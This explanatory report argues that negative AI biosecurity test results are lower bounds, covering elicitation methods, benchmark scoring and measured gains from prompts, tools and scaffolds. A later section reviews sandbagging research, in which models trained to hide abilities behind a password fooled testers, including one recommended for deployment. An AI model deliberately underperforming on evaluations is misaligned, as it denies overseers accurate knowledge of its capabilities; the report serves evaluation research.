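# Why negative tests of AI biological capability can understate the model that was tested

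## What is a negative biosecurity result, and what is elicitation?

Language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. Those collections include a good deal of specialised virology and bacteriology, so developers, governments and outside researchers test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of these tests are negative, meaning that the model scores below a level the testers regard as dangerous, or that people using it do no better than people with only the internet.

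A negative biosecurity result applies to a model used in a particular way. The same model may score higher next month because somebody writes a better prompt, gives it more time to reason, connects it to a search engine or trains it a little further. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that, in language model research generally, if testers do not report how they drew out a capability, their finding applies to one testing setup and readers cannot tell how far it extends. In the paper's audit, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering) stated whether reasoning was on or off. The audit covered fields such as medicine, law and education rather than biosecurity, and it did not rerun any of the tests, so it is unclear how many of the findings would change under a different setup.

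### Two kinds of null result

The term "null result" covers two findings that rest on different evidence. One comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers compare the model's score with either a danger threshold, the score at which the developer has decided in advance that stronger safeguards are needed, or an expert baseline, the average score of human specialists.

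Both comparisons depend on the test conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared models with experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. The models received only the question, without worked examples, through a standard multiple-choice procedure. A model that scores below the experts under these conditions might match or outperform them if it had a search tool and could reason for longer.

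The other kind of null result comes from studies with human participants. These studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. The result is null if the difference between the groups is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. A null result does not show that the model has no effect, because a study with few participants or few successes can miss a real difference. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no gain on the main outcome of its 2025 laboratory trial, but so few people in either group succeeded that the comparison provides limited information.

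Zhang and colleagues, who worked mostly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tested whether models help people with computer-based tasks, and the results were mostly positive. Novices with access to several models had about four times the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was a little over 17%, against roughly 5% for novices with the internet alone. But one of the eight task sets, a long virology exercise, showed no benefit. The group with models scored 0.534 and the group without them 0.582. The researchers suspect that their study design produced this result. They had given participants the key published paper, which removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have helped most. They had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some of the models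 refused some requests, and none of these problems reflects what the models knew.

In a human study, the participants do much of the elicitation themselves, so their habits affect the result. A benchmark has no participants, so the testers' choices affect the result instead.

### The main biology tests

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, one of three benchmarks that recur in this literature. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. About three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models in the spring of 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. Negative results against that expert baseline therefore come from older or weaker models.

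The scoring makes this test sensitive to small improvements. Each question lists several statements (4 to 10 in the format Zhang and colleagues used), and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones. Suppose a model judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It will get 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the questions right. If more careful answering raises its accuracy to 90% per statement, its score nearly doubles to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

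LAB-Bench (2024) is a multiple-choice test of ordinary biological research skills. Developers and biosecurity researchers use it because those skills overlap with the ones needed for weapons work. One part, ProtocolQA, presents a laboratory procedure that contains an error and asks for the correction. SeqQA asks for operations on DNA sequences, and CloningScenarios asks how to assemble and copy pieces of DNA. In *LABBench2*, a harder successor, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) explain that questions requiring a database lookup were among the hardest in 2024 because models then had little access to search tools, and that many of the sequence questions favoured anyone with DNA-editing software. Some of the low original scores therefore reflected a lack of tools as well as the models' ability. Leading models have since passed the human score on CloningScenarios, though Laurent and colleagues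 repeat their earlier caveats about how they obtained that score.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge more directly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses a smaller set of about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions cover knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, because publishing a list of the dangerous knowledge would itself be a hazard.

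Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Their caution about high scores is fair. Their inference from low scores holds only if the test drew out what the model knew and nobody adds the knowledge afterwards. They acknowledge that users can get round a model's refusals, and that further training can restore hazardous knowledge that a developer filtered out of the original training data.

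### Elicitation and its five levers

Elicitation is everything that a tester or user does to get a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists access to outside tools, prompts that encourage planning, choosing the best of several answers, and software that guides a model through repeated steps. It does not list further training, but a developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does. Together, the two lists reduce to five methods.

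Prompting is choosing how to word a request and what material to include with it. For example, a student whose PCR (the standard method of copying DNA) has failed can ask a model for the most likely cause. The same model may give a better answer if the student asks it to go through the reagents and temperatures one at a time before naming a cause.

Reasoning-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers, as opposed to during its training. For example, a model asked what flower colours to expect from a cross between two pea plants can reply at once, or use more compute by writing out every combination first. It can also answer ten times, and the user can keep the most frequent answer.

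Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Laurent and colleagues found that tools were especially helpful for calculating GC content, the share of the letters G and C in a stretch of DNA. A model may miscount several thousand letters on its own, but with a code interpreter it can run a short script that counts them correctly.

A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, check its work and continue over many steps. For example, a model might be asked to design primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark out the stretch to copy in PCR, for a tomato gene. In a scaffold, it can propose a pair of primers, run a simulated PCR and revise the pair until the simulation succeeds, whereas in a plain chat window it proposes a pair without testing it.

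Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. For example, a botanist might train a model on several thousand solved identification exercises so that it names plants from written descriptions more reliably. Unlike prompts, tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Strictly speaking, a fixed model is one set of weights, so fine-tuning produces a different model. It still belongs with the other elicitation methods because the user starts from the weights that the testers examined and adds only a small amount of training.

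Developers train most commercial models to decline dangerous requests, so a tester who meets a refusal learns little about what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they ran models alone on the long virology exercise, so those scores reflect both the models' safeguards and their ability. To avoid this problem, some testers use a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests. This removes one source of underestimation, but a helpful-only model can still score below its ability if it is tested with a plain prompt and no tools.

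The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that a test recorded and the best score that the same model could reach with the effort a given user could afford:

gap = best affordable score − recorded score

How much improvement is "affordable" depends on the user's resources. In an invented example, a model scores 40% in a test. A student with a free weekend might raise the score to 45%, and a team with engineers and a computing budget might raise it to 60%, so the gap is 5 points for the student and 20 for the team. The AI Security Institute therefore distinguishes malicious users by their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing. The developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise ties the effort in a test to the resources of the people the developer is worried about, but the reviewers wanted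 more detail on those resources. Without that detail, an outsider cannot judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

Testers can't directly observe the best score a model could reach with the available resources, so any figure for the gap between that score and the measured one is an estimate. They can only try more elicitation methods and see whether the score changes. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question. That seems right, and it means the gap may be close to zero for one task and large for another.

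### Why a result goes out of date

A null result can become outdated when new models appear. The Hindustan Times counted four new frontier models with better biological capabilities in the six months it took to publish the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models advise more accurately. This improvement between models does not establish that anyone could have got better advice from the models in the trial.

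A negative result can also become outdated as people learn to use the same model better, for example by attaching tools that did not exist at the time of the test. The AI Security Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Users may also become more skilled. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone scored 0.605 on LAB-Bench and novices with models scored 0.422, so the novices were missing much of the help the models could have given them. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of general academic knowledge, novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. User skill and better software overlap, because a programmer can build a skilled user's method into a scaffold, which lets a novice benefit from the method without learning it.

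This report covers better use of an unchanged model, including user skill where it affects what the model delivers. Gains from better use can be hard to separate from gains from new models, because a product can keep its name while its weights change. OpenAI offered several successive versions of GPT-4 under that one name, so a higher score for "GPT-4" in a later test could come from new weights, better elicitation or both. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by giving a dated version label, as Zhang and colleagues did when they ran the 6 May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models available to the novices in their study still changed, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through and the researchers added it. Only 11% of the participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

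## Why does testing a fixed model give a lower bound on what it can do?

Let S(m, e) stand for the score that a model m gets under elicitation e. A tester chooses one elicitation, t, and reports S(m, t). The risk depends on what somebody else could do with the model. Call that person or group the actor, and let E be the set of elicitation methods that the actor can afford. The score that matters is the highest one in that set:

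best affordable score = max S(m, e), over every e in E

If the actor could afford the tester's method, t belongs to E. The highest score in a set can't be lower than any other score in it, so

S(m, t) ≤ best affordable score

and the reported score is a lower bound. The elicitation gap is the difference between the two sides.

In the earlier example, a model scores 40% in its test and 60% when a funded team uses it. If the danger threshold is 50%, the tester has correctly reported a score below the threshold, but the model still exceeds it when the team uses it. A high score would be more conclusive because it proves that the model has the ability. If the tester had reached 55% with methods that a student could copy, a student could reach 55% too, and no later test could change that. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester used the wrong method.

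*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates this with a cybersecurity benchmark. In the first published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When another project put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. The 5% score was accurate, but it understated what the model could do.

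The resources a method requires include those needed to find it. A prompt that doubles a model's score is no use to an actor who would never think of it, but once somebody publishes the prompt, almost anyone can use it. E can therefore grow while the model stays the same, and the best score an actor can reach rises with it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some prompt would make it do so without supplying the capability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French dictionary. It is hard to show that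 a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might reveal it.

An assessment of misuse should count the dictionary, because an actor who owns one can paste it in, and the harm depends on what the model and the dictionary achieve together. The set E is therefore wider than the set of reasonable prompts, and a test that uses prompts alone covers only part of it.

### What the argument assumes

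The inequality holds for any set of numbers, but it is informative about a model's ability only if the scores measure that ability. Scores can be too high for several reasons.

Lucky guesses can make a test score overstate what a model can do. In a quiz of 20 four-option questions like those in WMDP, a model that guesses at random has about a one in ten chance of scoring 40% or more. With a thousand questions, that chance is negligible. Memorised answers can also inflate a score, and they are harder to rule out because a longer test doesn't remove them. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may repeat an answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind.

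Even a clean score is a lower bound only for tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same source correctly, but it might do better or worse on real tasks, which don't come from that source.

Testers must also avoid fitting the elicitation to the test. Suppose a model's true ability is 40%, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions and reports the best result. Chance alone moves each result by about 5 points, so if the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will be around 49%. That 9-point gain is due to chance, and the winning prompt would score about 40% on new questions. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

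These errors all inflate scores, so they don't make a low score less reassuring. They matter more when someone claims that better elicitation has overturned a null result, because the apparent gain may come from guessing, memorised answers or a prompt that happened to suit the questions.

### How a small gain can overturn a null result

Suppose a laboratory task has ten steps, all of which have to go right, and a person with a model's advice gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The person completes the task in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of attempts. If better elicitation improves the advice so that each step succeeds 90% of the time, the task's success rate more than triples, to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

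This could determine whether a trial gets a null result or a positive one. If 40 people attempt the task with only the internet and get each step right 75% of the time, about 2 will finish. If another 40 also have the model and get each step right 80% of the time, about 4 will finish. No statistical test could reliably distinguish 2 successes from 4 in groups of that size, so the researchers would report a null result. If the second group got each step right 90% of the time with the same model, about 14 would finish, and the difference would be clear.

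The example depends on the starting point. If people begin at 50% per step and improve to 60%, their chance of completing all ten steps rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and a trial of 80 people would almost certainly not detect the improvement. The example also assumes that every step improves. If one step is beyond both the person and the model, better advice on the other nine doesn't help.

This calculation may also understate the gain, because people can repeat a failed step. If they notice every failure and can try each step twice, an 80% chance per attempt becomes 96% per step, and they complete the task 66% of the time. A model that helps people notice their mistakes could therefore matter more than one that gives better instructions. Real laboratory work has some of each of these features, so the arithmetic shows only that a null result can be fragile. A particular null result may still be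 quite robust.

### Does this make every negative result worthless?

If a low score can always be blamed on too little effort, it seems that no test could count as evidence of safety. Somebody who believes a model is dangerous can answer each low score by saying that the next method might succeed. This makes their belief unfalsifiable, and developers would have little reason to run tests whose negative results nobody will accept.

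Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept much of this. They argue that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely mainly on tests to ensure safety. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) takes a milder view and recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. But setting that margin requires an estimate of the gap between measured and actual capability.

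A failed search for a dangerous ability can be good evidence that the ability is absent, though not proof. How good depends on how likely the search was to find the ability if it existed. Suppose, for illustration, that before a test there is a 50% chance that an actor could get a dangerous score from a model. If the testers' methods would reveal that ability 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 9%. If their methods would reveal it 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 44%. Two negative results with identical scores can therefore deserve very different amounts of confidence.

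The objection also sets a higher standard than a test for misuse has to meet. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, testers have to consider only what humans can get the model to do. They don't need to find the highest score any method could produce, only to do at least as well as someone trying to misuse the model. This is demanding but possible in principle.

### When a test can approach an upper bound

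If the testers' elicitation is at least as good as everything in E, the inequality turns round:

S(m, t) ≥ best affordable score

A low score then does rule out a dangerous score for that actor. Redwood Research describes the testers in this case as stand-ins for the actor, and says that judging them means comparing their labour and skill with the actor's. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably has more people than there are lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled than a typical terrorist. If the contractors can't get a dangerous result out of the model, a lone terrorist is unlikely to.

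Testers may also have access that the public lacks, such as a helpful-only version of the model or permission to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart note that this advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure, since anyone who steals them can do whatever the testers did.

The comparison is harder for states, because nobody outside a government knows how many skilled people it could assign to the job. Testers therefore can't show that they have drawn more out of a model than a state could. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this may matter less while models remain near human ability, because a state with its own experts might find it easier to do the work without a model. They were still pessimistic about testing in 2024, and thought it extremely likely that testers were overlooking ways to cause harm or drawing out too little of what models could do.

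The comparison also weakens over time. Redwood Research limits its argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When researchers publish a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it as easily as the terrorist can, so a developer can keep the bound up to date by repeating the test. If the new result is dangerous, the developer can respond as long as the model is still on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the developer can repeat the test but can't withdraw the model, so the testers would have to anticipate every improvement that any researcher might later make.

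The testers also need to keep working until more effort no longer raises the score. If a first week of work takes a model from 40% to 50%, a second to 53% and a third to 53.5%, a fourth week of the same work probably won't add much. But the score may have levelled off because of the method rather than the model. A team that has run out of good prompts might gain another 15 points by giving the model a search tool, so a plateau is better evidence of the model's limit when several different kinds of elicitation produce similar scores.

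### What happened when researchers knew the true ability

Testers usually can't check whether they have found everything a model can do, because nobody knows its true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed what each model could do, and the researchers then tried to recover that score without the password. They were partly interested in whether future models might underperform deliberately, but the experiment also measures how well an elicitation method finds an ability that the model is known to have.

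Fine-tuning models on good examples usually recovered performance they had learned to hide. When the task required a long answer, such as a computer program or a solution to a mathematics problem, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often restored hidden performance in others. In a small artificial task, fine-tuning recovered the ability both in models that had learned to hide it from the start of their training and in models that had learned to hide it later, but the first group needed two to four times as much data.

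Training worked less well when the examples were poor. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the scores levelled off below the true ability, however many examples they added. Testers who saw only that plateau would have mistaken it for the model's limit. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 on weapons and cyber capabilities, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude. Good examples weren't always enough either. When the task was to explain a mistake in code, the models stayed well below their true ability even after training on high-quality explanations.

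The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This requires a way to recognise a right answer, but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that got so few problems right that there was little to reward.

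Later studies have mostly repeated the main result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the AI Security Institute and its partners tested five models, two of which another team had trained to hide abilities. In 160 person-hours without fine-tuning, the testers misjudged four of the five and recommended one of the two that were hiding abilities as the only model fit to deploy. Prompting was unreliable, and some honest models improved more with new prompts than that model did. Training the models not to refuse requests also failed to raise the scores of the two hiding abilities, so testing a helpful-only version wouldn't have exposed them. Fine-tuning on one correct example of the task recovered the full performance of both, but the testers ran out of time to try it on the second, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterward.

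The same study shows that fine-tuning can overshoot. On a set of hacking challenges, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35. Honest models sometimes improved as well, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. The testers kept whichever version of the fine-tuned model scored highest on the test, so part of the excess may come from fitting the model to the test. Part of it may be real learning, which would count towards the best score within reach of any actor who can fine-tune. The study doesn't separate these two effects.

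Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, repeated the check on eleven smaller open-weight models, mainly with school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance on questions kept out of the training. (A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model did slightly better than it had with the password.) They also tested a model with a second layer of protection, which disrupts its internal processing when the password is missing. None of the methods they tried on it, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%, even though the model still answered almost as well as the original when it had the password. Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*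 (2026).

This is fairly strong evidence that testers who can fine-tune, and who have good examples, will find an ability hidden by a simple password lock. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary case, in which a model does badly because nobody has asked it in the right way. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained most of their models to do the task well, which made good answers easier to draw out, and they warn that an ordinary model might need far more examples. Their experiments also leave out tools, scaffolds and large fine-tuning runs that teach a model something new. As Redwood Research points out, such an experiment can check recovery only up to a level of performance that the researchers have already seen, so there is no password score to compare with if a model has an ability that nobody has managed to draw out.

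## How much can a finished model gain without being retrained from scratch?

Most measurements of how much elicitation can improve a finished model come from programming, mathematics and general knowledge rather than biology. The five- to twentyfold figure mentioned earlier comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its main training at a small fraction of the training cost. Its numbers come from the papers that introduced each technique, not from new experiments.

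### Converting gains into training compute

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, because five more points on a mathematics test may represent a bigger improvement than five more points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated how much more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain:

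compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute the developer used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced model's score.

One way to improve a finished model is verification, which Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested on school mathematics problems in 2021. The researchers had a version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters (individual weights) attempt 7,500 practice problems 100 times each. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. For each new problem, the original model generated 100 solutions, and the researchers used the one the verifier rated highest. With this help, the model outscored a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on the practice problems but tested without a verifier.

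OpenAI had trained both versions on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so their training compute was proportional to their size. The large model therefore used about 26 times as much compute as the small one (175 / 6.7). Because the enhanced small model beat the large one, an unenhanced model would need more than 26 times the small model's compute to match it, so the gain is greater than 26.

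Setting up verification took little compute. The fine-tuning used 7,500 × 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05% of the 300 billion used in the original training. But answering a question then took about 200 times as much compute, because one model had to write 100 solutions and the other had to read them. That would be a heavy burden for a company with millions of users, but not for somebody with a few important questions.

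Davidson and colleagues sort the enhancements into five classes. Three of these, prompting, tools and scaffolds, are the methods described earlier. Solution choice, which includes verification, uses reasoning-time compute to produce several answers and pick one. Data enhancements provide better material for fine-tuning. The table gives an example of each class, with Davidson and colleagues' estimates.

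| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one group of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
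| Scaffolding | A program that explores many sequences of actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verification | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science; over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures each improvement to a finished model by how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the gains it could estimate were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Making the improvement typically took a one-time amount of compute under 1% of that used in the original training. That figure excludes human work. One improvement required people to label 800,000 separate steps of reasoning, which would take about 1,100 hours at five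 seconds each.

### How far to trust the multipliers

A compute-equivalent gain depends as much on how well extra training works as on how well the enhancement works. If ten times the training compute adds only 2 points on some test, a prompt that adds 2 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

The estimates can also be very sensitive to small differences in benchmark scores. On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a scaffold called LATS raised GPT-3.5's score to 71, from 32 with a simpler scaffold. Without any scaffold, GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with perhaps ten times the compute, scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. If every 15 points requires ten times the compute, the 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4 had been 20 points ahead, the same calculation would give about 90. Davidson and colleagues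 describe the estimate as very uncertain.

The same problem affects estimates of the gain from asking a model to reason step by step. The gain was about 9 or more on several tests with Google's PaLM models. But the largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from another developer, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, and they couldn't get a meaningful figure for the eighth. Part of the drop is because the newer tests contained less mathematics.

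Researchers tend to publish results on tests where their technique does well, and the review usually kept the highest gain it could find for each test. The multipliers are therefore evidence that inexpensive improvements can be large, but they probably exaggerate what a typical technique adds to a typical task.

### How much the developer's own training adds

METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, measured gains directly in an experiment it published in March 2024. The experiment used 195 tasks, including fixing faulty servers, building simple websites and answering difficult science questions with web access. The models worked as agents, meaning that a scaffold let them take one action after another until they submitted an answer.

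METR first compared versions of GPT-4 using a simple scaffold, the software around the model. The base model, which OpenAI had trained on text but not yet taught to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points), even with a worked example in its prompt. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30% (plus or minus 6). METR then improved the scaffold for that version by adjusting the prompts and adding tools for browsing and editing files. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose between them. The success rate rose to 38% (plus or minus 6).

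OpenAI's further training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR gained by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points, so the result doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

Both figures have other weaknesses. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and it chose tasks of medium difficulty, where differences between agents show up most. These choices could make the gains look too large. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. It tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model well to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

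Testing only the base model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do. The public release already included the larger of the two gains, but a tester can still get poor results from it by using a worse scaffold. Two scaffolds published by other people did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

### An attempt to forecast the gains

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, also from March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly such gains accumulate. They did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, which wanted to know how much more capable a stolen or open-weight model might become after release.

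They extended the 2023 list, adjusted each gain to fit an imagined "average task", and estimated a combined gain for each of the five classes. They expected the classes to overlap, so they counted the largest gain in full and gave each later one less weight:

total gain = G₁ × G₂^M × G₃^(M²) × G₄^(M³) × G₅^(M⁴)

G₁ is the largest gain and G₅ the smallest. M was set at 0.6, largely by judgement. With the latest gains for the five classes, which are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, the formula gives a total of about 45,000. The total would be about 1,200 if M were 0.3, and about 2.4 million if M were 0.8.

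The forecast has the same problem. With M at 0.6, the total grew about tenfold a year, but values that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible gave anything from fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They also pointed out that newer enhancements often use more compute per answer, so the trend partly reflects higher spending. They expected gains on some tasks to be limited, since no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended experiments that keep the model fixed and measure its performance directly.

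### Measurements on recent models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another had it write a complete plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

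On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. On the easier questions, their gaps were 3 to 6 points. These figures exclude runs damaged by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the 28-point gap to 14. Opus was the strongest of the three Claude models Starace tested and had the largest gap on the harder questions, although he had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

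The experiment has important limits. Starace is an independent researcher working alone, and he ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the gaps might differ in normal use. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which could explain some of its results. The best of three scores will usually be higher than the worst by chance alone, so the small gaps may mean little.

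Elaborate scaffolds don't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models. It measured performance by the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple scaffold. GPT-5 seemed to do slightly worse in Codex than in METR's scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

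METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. Claude Code and Codex are both designed for a person to check the work from time to time, which METR's tasks don't allow. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering the user more help, even though there was no user.

The same product can be much more useful on another kind of task. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models on several agent tests, and found that Claude models did exceptionally well at reproducing published research when run in Claude Code. On GAIA, replacing a general scaffold with a specialised one helped some models and harmed others. On a test of scientific programming, the same change made every model more accurate and cheaper to run.

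In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. A saving that large could widen the elicitation gap for a user with little money, even if the best possible score stayed the same. But Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold, and they warn that some of the specialised ones may be too closely tailored to a single test to work well elsewhere.

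The gain from longer reasoning is harder to measure separately, because developers now train models to use it. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute on three tests of science and mathematics. That estimate compares OpenAI's o1 with its older GPT-4o. The two models have different weights, so a user could not have obtained the whole gain by giving GPT-4o more time to reason.

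### Why the figures don't carry over to biology

Converting a compute-equivalent gain into points on a biology test requires knowing how scores on that test rise with training compute. If ten times the compute adds 15 points on one test and 3 on another, a tenfold gain would add five times as many points on the first. The gain may also differ between the two tests, as it did when the same tools helped with arithmetic but not translation.

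Techniques that produce many answers work best when there is a quick way to recognise a good one. In DeepMind's AlphaCode, a program-writing system, a small model that made a million attempts per problem outperformed a model about 30 times its size that made a thousand. The small model could use so many attempts because automatic tests discarded the programs that failed. Someone who asks a model why a virology experiment failed may have to repeat the experiment to check each answer, which can take days.

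The gains from different techniques can't simply be added together, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 40 questions wrong, a search tool corrects 20 of them and longer reasoning corrects 15. If 10 questions appear in both groups, the two together correct 25, not 35. When AlphaCode's developers added six improvements in sequence, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six slightly lowered the score. Some techniques may reinforce each other. For example, a search tool is of little use unless a scaffold lets the model read the results and search again.

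Many of the enhancements in the 2023 review are also standard in newer models. Developers now train models to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools, so a tester who applies those techniques will probably gain less than the original researchers did with GPT-3. Biology related to weapons could be an exception. METR noted in 2024 that developers may have done less to improve performance on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones, which would leave more easy gains for others to find. METR did not test this with its own tasks.

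## Do better prompts and longer reasoning raise biology scores?

Prompting and reasoning-time compute are separate methods, but they overlap in chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt asks the model to write out its steps. *Knowledge-Augmented Long-CoT Generation for Complex Biomolecular Reasoning* (2025) traces the technique to 2022, when researchers either showed models hand-written examples of reasoning or told them to think step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write out their steps by default. With many of these models, the user can change the length of the reasoning through a setting, without rewording the question.

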